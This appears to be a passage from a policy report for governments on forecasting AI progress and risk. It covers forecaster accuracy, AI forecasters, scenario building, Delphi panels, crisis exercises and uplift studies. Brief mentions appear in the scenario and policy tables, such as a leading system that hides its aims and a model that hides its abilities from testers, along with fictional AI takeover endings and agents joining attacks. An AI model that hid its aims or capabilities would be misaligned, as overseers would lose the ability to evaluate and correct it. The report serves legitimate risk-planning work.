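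They also propose a randomised trial, which would be the most direct test. A company would give some research teams its newest model and leave others with the previous one. If the new model scored three ECI points higher, teams using it would have to produce about 50% more research to meet the 15% standard for a self-sustaining loop. A gain of 10% would suggest that the feedback fades. The company would have to judge the research by its results, such as the compute saved in training the next model.

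## Asking experts, forecasters and AI systems for probabilities

A trend line can't show when the trend will break, and many questions, such as whether an AI agent will cause a serious power cut next year, have no trend to extend. For these, a government has to rely on judgement. It can survey AI researchers, recruit people with a record of accurate forecasts, or read the probabilities on a public forecasting website. Since 2026 it has also been able to buy forecasts from AI systems that do about as well as skilled people on questions about events a few months ahead.

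### How each source produces a number

A survey such as the one by Grace and colleagues combines many researchers' answers into one forecast, which shows what people in the field believed at the time. Most of these researchers have never had a forecast scored, so nobody knows whose answers deserve more weight.

The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel answers new questions every month. Its members include AI scientists, economists and superforecasters, who were among the most accurate forecasters in earlier tournaments on world politics. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each early survey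 and gave written reasons for their answers. Officials can use these reasons to tell whether two members disagree about the technology or read the question differently.

On the website Metaculus, anyone can enter a forecast and change it later. The site publishes a median of the forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. On prediction markets such as Polymarket, people bet money on whether events will happen. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens trades at 30 cents, the market's probability is roughly 30%.

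An AI forecaster is usually a language model with added software that takes it through a long research process. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial in which the blog's author asked one for the probability that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three subsidiary agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes it answered 7%, explaining among other things that more than 200 viruses cause colds. Many developers run several models on the same question and take the median answer.

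### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

(p − o)²

If an event happens, a 20% forecast scores (0.2 − 1)², or 0.64, and an 80% forecast scores 0.04. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 on every question.

Forecasters get the best expected score, where lower is better, by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect to score 0.21 by saying 70%, 0.25 by saying 50% and 0.30 by saying 100%.

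Forecasters' scores are comparable only if they answered the same questions. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred disasters a 1% chance and one of them happens, the average score is about 0.01, which looks very good but requires no skill beyond knowing that disasters are rare. The formula also gives a missed epidemic no greater penalty than a missed product launch, so a ministry still has to decide for itself how much each kind of error matters.

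### The 2022 tournament and its results

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 subject experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. They also tried to change one another's minds. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions with known answers by September 2025. The participants had given low probabilities to what AI systems went on to achieve:

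| Result by mid-2025 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If each row is scored as a yes-or-no question, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Both groups would have done much better by answering 50% every time. But all four results came largely from the same improvement in language models, so they are weaker evidence than four unrelated results would be.

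The forecasters were too optimistic about progress on climate, so they weren't simply sceptical of new technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than members of the public. Yet the typical individual did no better than two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule. A ministry should therefore calculate the trend forecast before paying for a panel, and ask panel members to explain any departure from it.

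### Why the institute thinks its experts are too slow

The panel has since underestimated progress again. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 soon scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

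The benchmark result is less dramatic than it looks, because the median forecast was wrong by only about three problems. According to a comment below the institute's post, the set had 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, for a total of three different problems.

The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon are more informative. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours.

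The forecast of growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December implies a doubling time of about seven months, close to METR's average since 2019. A four-month doubling time would have given 6.4 hours. The median expert also expected an eight-hour horizon in 2030, but at the seven-month pace it would arrive in autumn 2027. The experts apparently expected a slowdown that their short-range answers didn't reflect, and an official who had compared the two answers could have asked them why.

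Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that leading human and AI forecasters had given a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems with a $1 million prize each, in 2026. In September OpenAI claimed to have solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude. Independent mathematicians then confirmed by computer that every step of the proof was valid, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that a week earlier forecasters had expected a proof in 2035.

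A 5% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.90. Alpöge worked with Claude, and Live Science's *Predatory behavior* reports that he and a colleague accuse OpenAI of racing to beat them after learning of their work on Navier–Stokes, so the wording of this question would affect how a forecasting site settles it.

### The case that forecasters are not always too slow

Some forecasting experts see no special problem with forecasting AI. AI abilities tend to improve together, so the wrong forecasts since 2022 may amount to one large error that won't recur. Others think the standard technique fails for AI. Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little, but people who reasoned about AI from a general theory, such as the steady gains from larger models, have done better.

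Forecasters did better in other assessments. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found one clear failure, on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded an older survey of AI experts on 32 milestones and judged it "just right" overall, though the grading was subjective and came before the latest advances.

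Forecast dates have also moved later at times. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus's median date for artificial general intelligence fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The median was 2031 at the end of 2024, so it then moved two years later during a year in which benchmark scores rose quickly. A ministry that had assumed the date would keep getting earlier would have been wrong about 2025. Nobody yet knows which forecast was closest to the truth.

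The evidence of underestimation is strongest for benchmarks and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Officials shouldn't apply the same correction to forecasts of job losses or cyberattacks, which depend on many other things. Too few of the panel's questions on those topics have been settled to show whether its forecasts are too fast or too slow.

### What the headline dates refer to

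| Who and when | Milestone | Condition | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone adopts them | Science continues without major disruption | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, spring 2026 | Most panel members agree that a commercial system beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | This happens before 2100 | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters |
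| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a fixed list of tests, which includes a long conversation test and assembling a model car | None | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | A leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI to write code | Developers go as fast as is technically feasible | Mid-2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo, mid-2030 for Eli Lifland |

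Grace and colleagues' surveys come from AI Impacts. The AI Futures dates are taken from AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). In August, AI Futures moved its forecast dates slightly earlier, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

The panel's median date of 2050 is easy to misquote because it assumes that the milestone will arrive before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. On that assumption, the panel's chance of arrival was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The overall chance is 80% of this conditional chance, so it reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, around 2057.

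The AI Futures condition matters because OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. If such pauses become common, the milestone could arrive later than mid-2028 even if Kokotajlo judged the technology correctly. His date and the panel's can both be right, since AI could replace programmers long before it outperforms lawyers and managers. Because the dates refer to different events, averaging 2028 and 2050 would not give a forecast of either.

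### Known faults

Small changes in a question can move answers by decades, as the gap between "every task" and "every occupation" showed. The choice of scenarios can also shift answers. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025), objected that even the slowest of three scenarios offered to the panel described something close to artificial general intelligence by 2030, so respondents who expected much less had no suitable option.

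Selection bias is harder to correct. People who are optimistic about AI are more likely to make a career in it, and Sarma and colleagues warn that technologists may be over-represented on forecasting platforms. They also describe a possible tendency for people to place artificial general intelligence 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked, though the data are limited. When respondents gave their answers, AI Impacts' date of 2042 was 17 years away and the panel's date of 2050 was 24 years away.

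Betting money on forecasts can improve or distort them. A person with shares in an AI company may want the public to expect rapid progress, and can move the price cheaply in a market with few traders. Other traders also have little reason to correct errors in long-range markets. If a contract that pays $1 if an event doesn't happen by 2040 costs 90 cents, a trader certain that the event won't happen would have to wait 14 years for a return of less than 1% a year.

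The most serious problem is the lack of long-range forecasts with known outcomes. The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament will resolve in 2030. The institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. A minister therefore can't use short-range Brier scores to decide which side is right about long-term danger.

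### Forecasts that change the outcome

Suppose an attack on water utilities has a 30% chance if the government does nothing and a 10% chance if it pays for better defences, and the government will pay only if the forecast is at least 20%. No single number the forecaster publishes can be correct. If the forecaster publishes 30%, the government pays and the chance falls to 10%. If the forecaster foresees this and publishes 10%, the government does nothing and the chance stays at 30%.

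The forecaster can avoid the problem by publishing both figures, 30% without the defences and 10% with them. If the government then pays for the defences, the office should record that the government acted on the warning. Otherwise, if no attack comes, people may treat the warning as a false alarm and ignore the next one.

Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. If investors believe that artificial general intelligence is five years away, they may pay for the chips that make it possible, and a government that fears a rival will build it first may fund a race. Forecasters who try to account for other people's reactions can misjudge them. Epoch AI suggests that some respondents set their Cybench forecasts too low because they expected developers to hide high scores for fear of scrutiny.

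### How good AI forecasters are

Between January and April 2026, Metaculus compared a team of the best AI forecasters with a team of ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. On the scale used in Metaculus (2026), zero means equal accuracy and a negative score means the humans did better. The AI team scored −1.25 (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37), compared with −20.03 in the previous contest in 2025. However, nine of the ten professionals individually outscored every AI system.

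On 5 September an AI system became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. Hindustan Times notes that the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters and that the questions covered only four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, calls such tournaments "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests.

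The claim that AI systems forecast as well as superforecasters rests mainly on ForecastBench, an ongoing test that draws half its questions from data series such as share prices and half from prediction platforms. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the institute had last collected the superforecasters' answers in 2024 and used a statistical adjustment to compare them with later AI systems.

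*Not So Fast* (Good Judgment, 2026) objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, unlike the teams Good Judgment employs. Good Judgment sells forecasts by such teams, so it has an interest in the result. The paper's stronger objection is that AI systems may be copying the market prices they are given. Forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that no ForecastBench entrant, human or AI, had reliably beaten the price it was given. A system that copies prices would score well on the test but would not help a ministry whose question has no market.

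AI forecasters are weakest, or least tested, on several kinds of question that governments ask most often. About a year ago the institute found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a new rule would change the chance of an attack. Nobody has properly tested them over periods of years. They have also underestimated AI progress, as people have. Researchers at the institute say that telling a system to expect fast progress only makes it raise all its AI estimates, without working out what fast progress would imply.

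### Using them in a government office

The main attraction of AI forecasts is their price. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars for an AI forecast that takes ten minutes. At $3 each, an office could have an AI system answer 200 narrow questions every week for about $31,000 a year, roughly the price of three human forecasts. Staff would investigate any answer that moved by more than, say, ten percentage points and read its sources. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, considers such frequent updates the main advantage of AI forecasters, and would go further and use forecasts based on companies' internal data to trigger regulation.

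Governments have begun to buy forecasting services. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the forecasting company Mantic has worked for the British government.

Before relying on an AI system, the office should test it on questions from the office's field whose answers nobody knows yet. Tests on past events are unreliable because the system may already have information about the outcome, and telling it to ignore that information doesn't work well. The office should also hide market prices from the system on some questions, and compare its forecasts with a simple trend line.

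A government then has to combine the answers. Suppose five forecasters give an event probabilities of 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%. The mean is 21% and the median is 10%. The median is safer if the forecaster who said 60% misread the question, but it discards useful information if that forecaster knows something the others don't, so someone should read the forecasters' reasons before combining their answers. In Metaculus's spring contest, medians of two to ten leading AI systems all did about equally well, and adding weaker systems beyond that made the result worse.

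A median can be too cautious when forecasters have separate evidence. Suppose three people each start at 50% and independently find evidence that justifies 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Their median is 70%, but their combined evidence justifies odds of 343 to 27, or 93%. If all three had instead read the same newspaper article, 70% would be right. AI systems built on similar models and reading the same news are closer to sharing one article, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it appears.

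Once the outcomes of enough questions are known, the office can correct for consistent errors such as overconfidence. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that one such statistical correction improved AI systems' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016 on average, a small but reliable gain. The office would need a separate correction for questions about AI progress, because those forecasts have mostly been too low.

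People will still have to handle the long-range and conditional questions, but they can use AI for the research. *AI Forecasting in 2026* describes an experiment with 991 participants in which people with an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, now a very old model, forecast 24% to 28% more accurately. Forecasters should write down their own probability before they see the AI's, so that the office can later compare the two and find out which questions still need a person.

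## Using scenarios and exercises where probabilities fail

Suppose a ministry asks ten experts for the chance that AI systems will do most AI research by 2030. Five answer about 5% and five about 80%. The mean is 42.5%, which none of them believes. That number is a poor basis for a plan because the two groups expect very different futures, though it might still be the best one for placing a bet.

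The ministry would learn more by asking each expert what evidence would change their mind. If one group would look at the supply of chips and the other at how well agents choose experiments, they disagree about what causes progress. Another round of estimates probably won't settle that, so officials should stop asking for a single probability. Sarma and colleagues report that even people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk.

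Governments should also set probabilities aside when they need to prepare for surprises. Before July 2026, hardly anyone would have thought to ask how likely it was that hundreds of agents in a test would join an attack on another company. A government that wants to know how it would cope with such an event has to practise its response. Sarma and colleagues compare this with defence planning, in which officials prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

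### Horizon scanning

Horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs of change that are not yet on the policy agenda. A small team first sets the scope, such as "ways AI could disrupt payments within five years", and chooses its sources. These should extend well beyond the national press to include job advertisements, software repositories, insurers' policy wordings and trade forums in several languages. Each scanner writes a short note on any development that would matter if it grew.

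The team then looks for notes that support one another. For example, an insurer might stop covering damage caused by AI agents. That alone may mean nothing, but if accountants on a forum are also complaining about agents that pay false invoices, firms may already be losing money in ways that no incident database records. People outside the team then judge how serious each group of signals could be and how soon the government would have to respond.

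The minister needs about a page listing perhaps five signals, the department that will follow each one, and the evidence that would justify either making a proper forecast or dropping the signal. Scanners rarely get into trouble for including a signal, so the list will keep growing without a rule for removing signals. The team should also keep a record of the dropped signals and check after a few years how many turned out to matter.

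### Building scenarios

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, explains how to reduce a long list of uncertainties to a few usable scenarios. The office built its first set in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts. It chose five factors that were both important and uncertain: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. Two extreme outcomes for each factor gave 32 possible combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other and removed the combinations that made no sense, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

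The office published that set in April 2025 and replaced it in June 2026. The new version treats job losses as a sixth factor, separate from adoption, and again has five scenarios:

| Progress by 2030 | Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slow Burn | Firms give AI little autonomy, and defences mostly keep up with attackers |
| Slows | Open Frontier | Open-weight models nearly match closed ones, and attackers generally outpace defenders |
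| Continues | Augmented Growth | AI mostly helps workers, and unemployment stays stable |
| Continues | Transformation Economy | AI replaces many workers, and most of the profits leave the UK |
| Accelerates | Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at nearly every mental task, and the leading system hides its aims |

The pairs of scenarios are the most useful part of the design. Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same AI capabilities but very different levels of harm, so a ministry that plans only for fast and slow progress would miss the difference in harm.

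The office gives no likelihoods. More data can resolve some of this kind of uncertainty, as the OECD's scenarios show, although the office argues otherwise. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes futures in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It uses information up to October 2025 and assumes that, if progress stalls, the time horizon will level off at 274 minutes, twice the longest then observed. On the same tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes in November 2025, before the OECD published the paper in February 2026. The difference was well within METR's error, but later models far exceeded 274 minutes.

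Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the OECD assumed. A scenario without a probability can therefore still turn out wrong if it contains a number, which is a good reason to include numbers.

Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities either, but the nine experts they interviewed expected performance in 2030 to match the two middle scenarios, though all of them considered a wide range plausible. A minister shown the four scenarios as equals would not learn this. The British set includes no scenario in which progress stops, since even its lowest capability score means systems substantially better than those of 2026. A department that wants to know whether its plans depend on further progress would have to add such a scenario.

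A minister can use a list of the current plans that would fail in each future, along with the early signs that would show which future is approaching. The stories are a step towards producing both.

### The policy Delphi

A Delphi is a survey in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers in between. Anonymity lets a junior researcher contradict a famous one. Researchers at RAND developed the method in the 1950s to bring experts towards a shared forecast. The policy Delphi, which Murray Turoff proposed in 1970, is meant to bring out disagreement instead. Panel members rate how desirable and how likely each policy is and explain their ratings. The next round concentrates on the points where they disagree.

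A 2024 policy Delphi survey of European specialists by Ojanen and colleagues showed a wide gap between what the panel wanted and what it expected. In the first round, 86% considered strong global governance of AI by the end of the decade desirable, but only 28% thought it likely. And 81% thought AI would probably develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up.

The form of the question also affected the panel's answers. Many members praised citizen participation in their comments, but the panel ranked it last among its priorities. In the second round, 80% rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation. One member pointed out that developers had promised the UK early access for testing and then not provided it. A comment like this is more useful to a minister than the percentage because officials can check it.

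Ojanen and colleagues departed from the usual method. They did not give the panel the full first-round results, and seven of the 19 people in the second round were new, so the study can't show whether anyone changed their mind after reading the others' arguments. Only 29 of the 203 people they invited took part, and people who favour regulation may have been more willing to answer.

A ministry that commissions a policy Delphi should ask for a short list of options with the main objection to each. It should also ask whether the panel disagrees about facts, which more research may settle, or about values, in which case the decision is for the minister and parliament.

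### Crisis exercises

In a crisis exercise, officials play their own roles in an invented emergency. The organisers first choose a decision to test, such as who can order a hospital to disconnect an AI agent, then write messages to release at set times. For example, at 9:00 the players learn that three hospitals have lost their appointment systems. At 11:00 a developer reports that one of its agents may be responsible but asks the government to keep this quiet. By noon the players may discover that each department thought another had the power to act. Observers record how long each decision took and what information was missing.

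In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran what it described as the federal government's first such exercise on AI. More than 50 specialists from agencies and companies spent four hours on a simulated security incident involving an AI system. This exercise and a second one that September led to a playbook, which CISA published in January 2025, on what companies can voluntarily tell the agency about an AI incident and what it will do with the information. The playbook doesn't explain where the participants went wrong, so other governments can't learn from their mistakes.

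Even a frank report on an exercise may achieve little. In October 2016 the British government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. The report concluded that the country's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic and listed 22 lessons. The government did not publish it until October 2020, months into the COVID-19 pandemic. After an exercise, a minister should therefore get a list of failures, each with a named official and a deadline, and a date for repeating the exercise.

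### Grading *AI 2027*

Most scenarios describe the world in a distant year, so nobody can check them until then. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is unusually easy to check because it proceeds almost month by month and includes many numbers. A fictional company develops AI that outperforms the best human programmers in March 2027, and uses it to speed up its own research. The story then splits into two endings, one in which AI kills nearly everyone and one in which the company slows down and people keep control.

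Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with events and estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. It later put the figure nearer 75%. At 65% of the predicted pace, a quantity predicted to double three times in a year would double only about twice, growing about fourfold instead of eightfold.

The grade shows that the scenario had the right direction but too fast a pace in its first year. The AI Futures Project deserves credit for publishing predictions that could be proved wrong. But it graded its own work, and a single average can hide the difference between an indicator that was on schedule and one that barely moved.

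At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 23 months from publication to the programming milestone in March 2027 become 35, which moves the milestone to March 2028. At 75%, they become 31, which moves it to autumn 2027. These dates assume that the pace stays constant, but the scenario's central claim is that AI will accelerate progress. The events of 2025 could hardly test that claim, because most of the acceleration in the scenario comes later. METR's investigation at Anthropic is more relevant evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland both helped write *AI 2027* and know its grade, yet in April 2026 their dates for a similar milestone were two years apart.

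The grade also can't show how likely either ending is. The first year of the story is the same in both endings, so a perfect score for 2025 would support them equally.

### A stress test

To stress-test a policy, officials assume that each future has arrived and ask whether the policy would still work. Xavier proposes that rules for AI should stay usable whether progress slows, continues or accelerates, though he hasn't tested his framework on real policies. Here are three invented policies for a British minister, tested against the Government Office for Science's scenarios:

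| Policy | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A licence for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Fails in Open Frontier, where attackers can download capable foreign models | Works while a few companies lead and compute still reflects capability | Fails, because the US controls the best systems and doesn't sell them |
| A testing institute that relies on voluntary access | Works for closed models, but can't recall open-weight ones | Works if the institute keeps replacing its tests | Fails if access comes months late or the model hides its abilities |
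| A duty on hospitals and water utilities to run for 72 hours without outside networks | Limits damage from attacks and from ordinary outages | Works if staff keep practising manual procedures | Helps, though 72 hours may be too short |

Only the duty on hospitals and utilities does some good in every scenario. It should include a yearly rehearsal for AI failures, because in Augmented Growth many workers depend on AI and struggle when it fails.

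Doing some good in every future is a low standard, though, and it favours modest policies. Suppose the licence would bring a net loss of £50 million if progress slows, a gain of £400 million if it continues and nothing if it accelerates. The duty would bring gains of £60 million, £150 million and £100 million in the same three futures. If the minister gives "continues" more than about a 30% chance and considers the other two equally likely, the licence is worth more on average. So a minister choosing between a safe policy and a potentially better one has to judge how likely each future is, even if only roughly.

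### Persuasive stories and unchanged plans

Adding detail to a scenario makes it less likely to happen, even though people find it easier to believe. If a scenario has five steps and each has a 70% chance once the previous one has happened, the chance that all five happen is 17%. In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second event can't be more likely than the first, yet the second group's estimate was more than three times as high, at 0.47% against 0.14%.

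Scenario writers often choose stories for their effect. The Centre for Future Generations says it chose the five scenarios in *The future of AI*, which range from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion, for being thought-provoking and diverse as well as plausible. That is reasonable for a workshop, but people may remember the most dramatic story as the most likely one. Organisers can reduce this risk by giving every scenario the same length and amount of detail, and by asking participants to explain what could prevent each one.

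People who commission scenarios can also end up with ones that suit them. When the British health department adapted the government's scenarios, it assumed that AI would become advanced and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It reasoned that the important question was how the health system would use such AI. But without the two scenarios in which AI progresses slowly, the department can't find out whether its plans would waste money if AI disappoints. It also left out Open Frontier, in which attackers have the upper hand. Someone outside the department should choose the scenarios, and in at least one of them the department's favourite project should fail.

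The Government Office for Science reports that departments have used its scenarios widely to test policies. Its case study of the health department describes the interviews and analysis in detail, but does not mention any plan that the department changed as a result. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* reports that the OECD's scenarios contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026. Outsiders can trace that use, but it led to another report rather than a law or a budget.

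Few departments check whether their scenarios changed a decision, although doing so takes little work. Before a workshop, a department can write down its plan, budget and the assumptions behind them. A month later it records what it changed and why, and after a year someone else checks whether the changes lasted. If several workshops in a row change nothing, either the plans were already robust or the department is wasting its time, and an outside reviewer can read the records to find out which.

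## Studying security risks before anyone is harmed

A scenario describing an AI-assisted attack on a hospital can't show whether any current model could carry one out, or whether the attackers would have succeeded without AI. Researchers can establish some of this by experiment, years before there are enough incidents to analyze statistically.

### Five kinds of study

A threat model is an explicit account of who could cause what harm, through what steps, and what currently stops them. For a water utility, it might describe a criminal group that wants a ransom, must get from the office network to the pumps, and doesn't yet have anyone who understands the pumps' control system. Each of these claims may be wrong, and the other kinds of study can check some of them.

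A capability evaluation tests what a model can do under stated conditions, even if no one has used it that way yet. In this case, testers would check whether a model can work with the control system. An uplift study measures how much AI helps by comparing people who work with it and people who work without it. Skilled people test safeguards by trying to get the public version of a model to help with something it should refuse. A quantitative risk model then combines these results with estimates of how often criminals will attempt attacks and how much damage they will do.

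| Study | Question | Rough cost | Commonest false conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Who could cause the harm, how, and what stops them? | A few experts for some weeks | A plausible attack is a likely one |
| Capability evaluation | Can the model do what the attacker needs? | Months to build a realistic test, then perhaps a few hundred dollars a run | A model that passes makes the attack easy for anyone, and one that fails is safe |
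| Uplift study | How much better do people do with the model? | Thousands of hours of participants' time | No significant difference means no effect |
| Test of safeguards | Can a determined user get the public version to help? | Skilled testers for weeks, again after each change | If the testers failed, everyone will |
| Quantitative risk model | How much harm should we expect, and which input matters most? | Months of work by analysts and expert panels | A precise result reflects precise knowledge |

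Governments have far more capability evaluations than uplift studies because evaluations are cheaper to repeat. However, a large biology experiment showed that a high test score can be a misleading measure of danger.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

By 2025 the best models outscored specialists on written biology tests, including AISI's private questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models helped beginners do practical work. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological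 requests.

The trial lasted eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants spent about 22,600 hours on it in total. They worked alone on five tasks that together simulated making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus that causes no known disease. Nobody taught the participants the techniques. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

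Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without it (6.6%) completed that sequence. A difference of one person is too small to show which group was better.

The other results mildly favour AI. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about 6% of the time. People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

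They then pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes everything from a moderate reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is better for planning the next trial than for proving an effect.

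### Why test scores did not carry over

Experts write the questions in biology tests, so they already contain the right technical terms and relevant facts. A novice has to work out what to ask and often can't recognise a wrong answer. For one task in the trial, the models frequently recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI ordered materials sooner than those without it but were no more likely to order the right ones.

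Practical skill is also hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video shows what a technique should look like. A written test can't measure how well a model teaches hands-on skills.

Participants who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, so encouraging people to use them more may not be enough. Using the models better might still have helped, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model.

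Participants were poor judges of how much AI helped. Between the second and eighth weeks, those with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. A ministry that surveyed people without access to a model could therefore easily overestimate the model's danger.

### What the trial leaves open

Before the trial, subject experts and superforecasters had predicted that 12% of participants would complete the core sequence with the internet and 27% with AI. Hong and colleagues calculated that, because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of a 6.6% completion rate, researchers would need roughly 500 to 600 people. They could save money by choosing easier tasks or allowing more time, so that more people finish.

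The forecasters who underestimated AI on benchmarks may thus have overestimated it here. Adjusting every AI forecast towards faster progress would have made this one less accurate.

The result also applies only to the models of mid-2025. Participants got GPT-5 about two weeks before the study ended and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before, and they used no later model. Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised tools make fewer of the errors that held participants back, and that people are getting better at using AI. They warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate. A trained biologist might gain more than a novice from the same model because they can spot its mistakes, or less because they already know most of the answers.

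The trial was easier than a real attack in one way, because the researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials. An attacker would have to obtain both without attracting attention. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all three developers, helped fund the study and advised on its design, but had no authority over it. Blind judging and an analysis plan registered before anyone saw the groups' results also reduced the risk of bias.

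A government that relies on this trial should pay to repeat it with current models on the same tasks. Otherwise, it knows only that AI's effect on novices was probably modest in August 2025.

### Simulated company networks

In cybersecurity, a model can attempt the whole attack itself, so researchers can test it without human participants. AISI started with puzzles that each have a hidden answer. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models, and took little account of defenders who monitor a network. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over.

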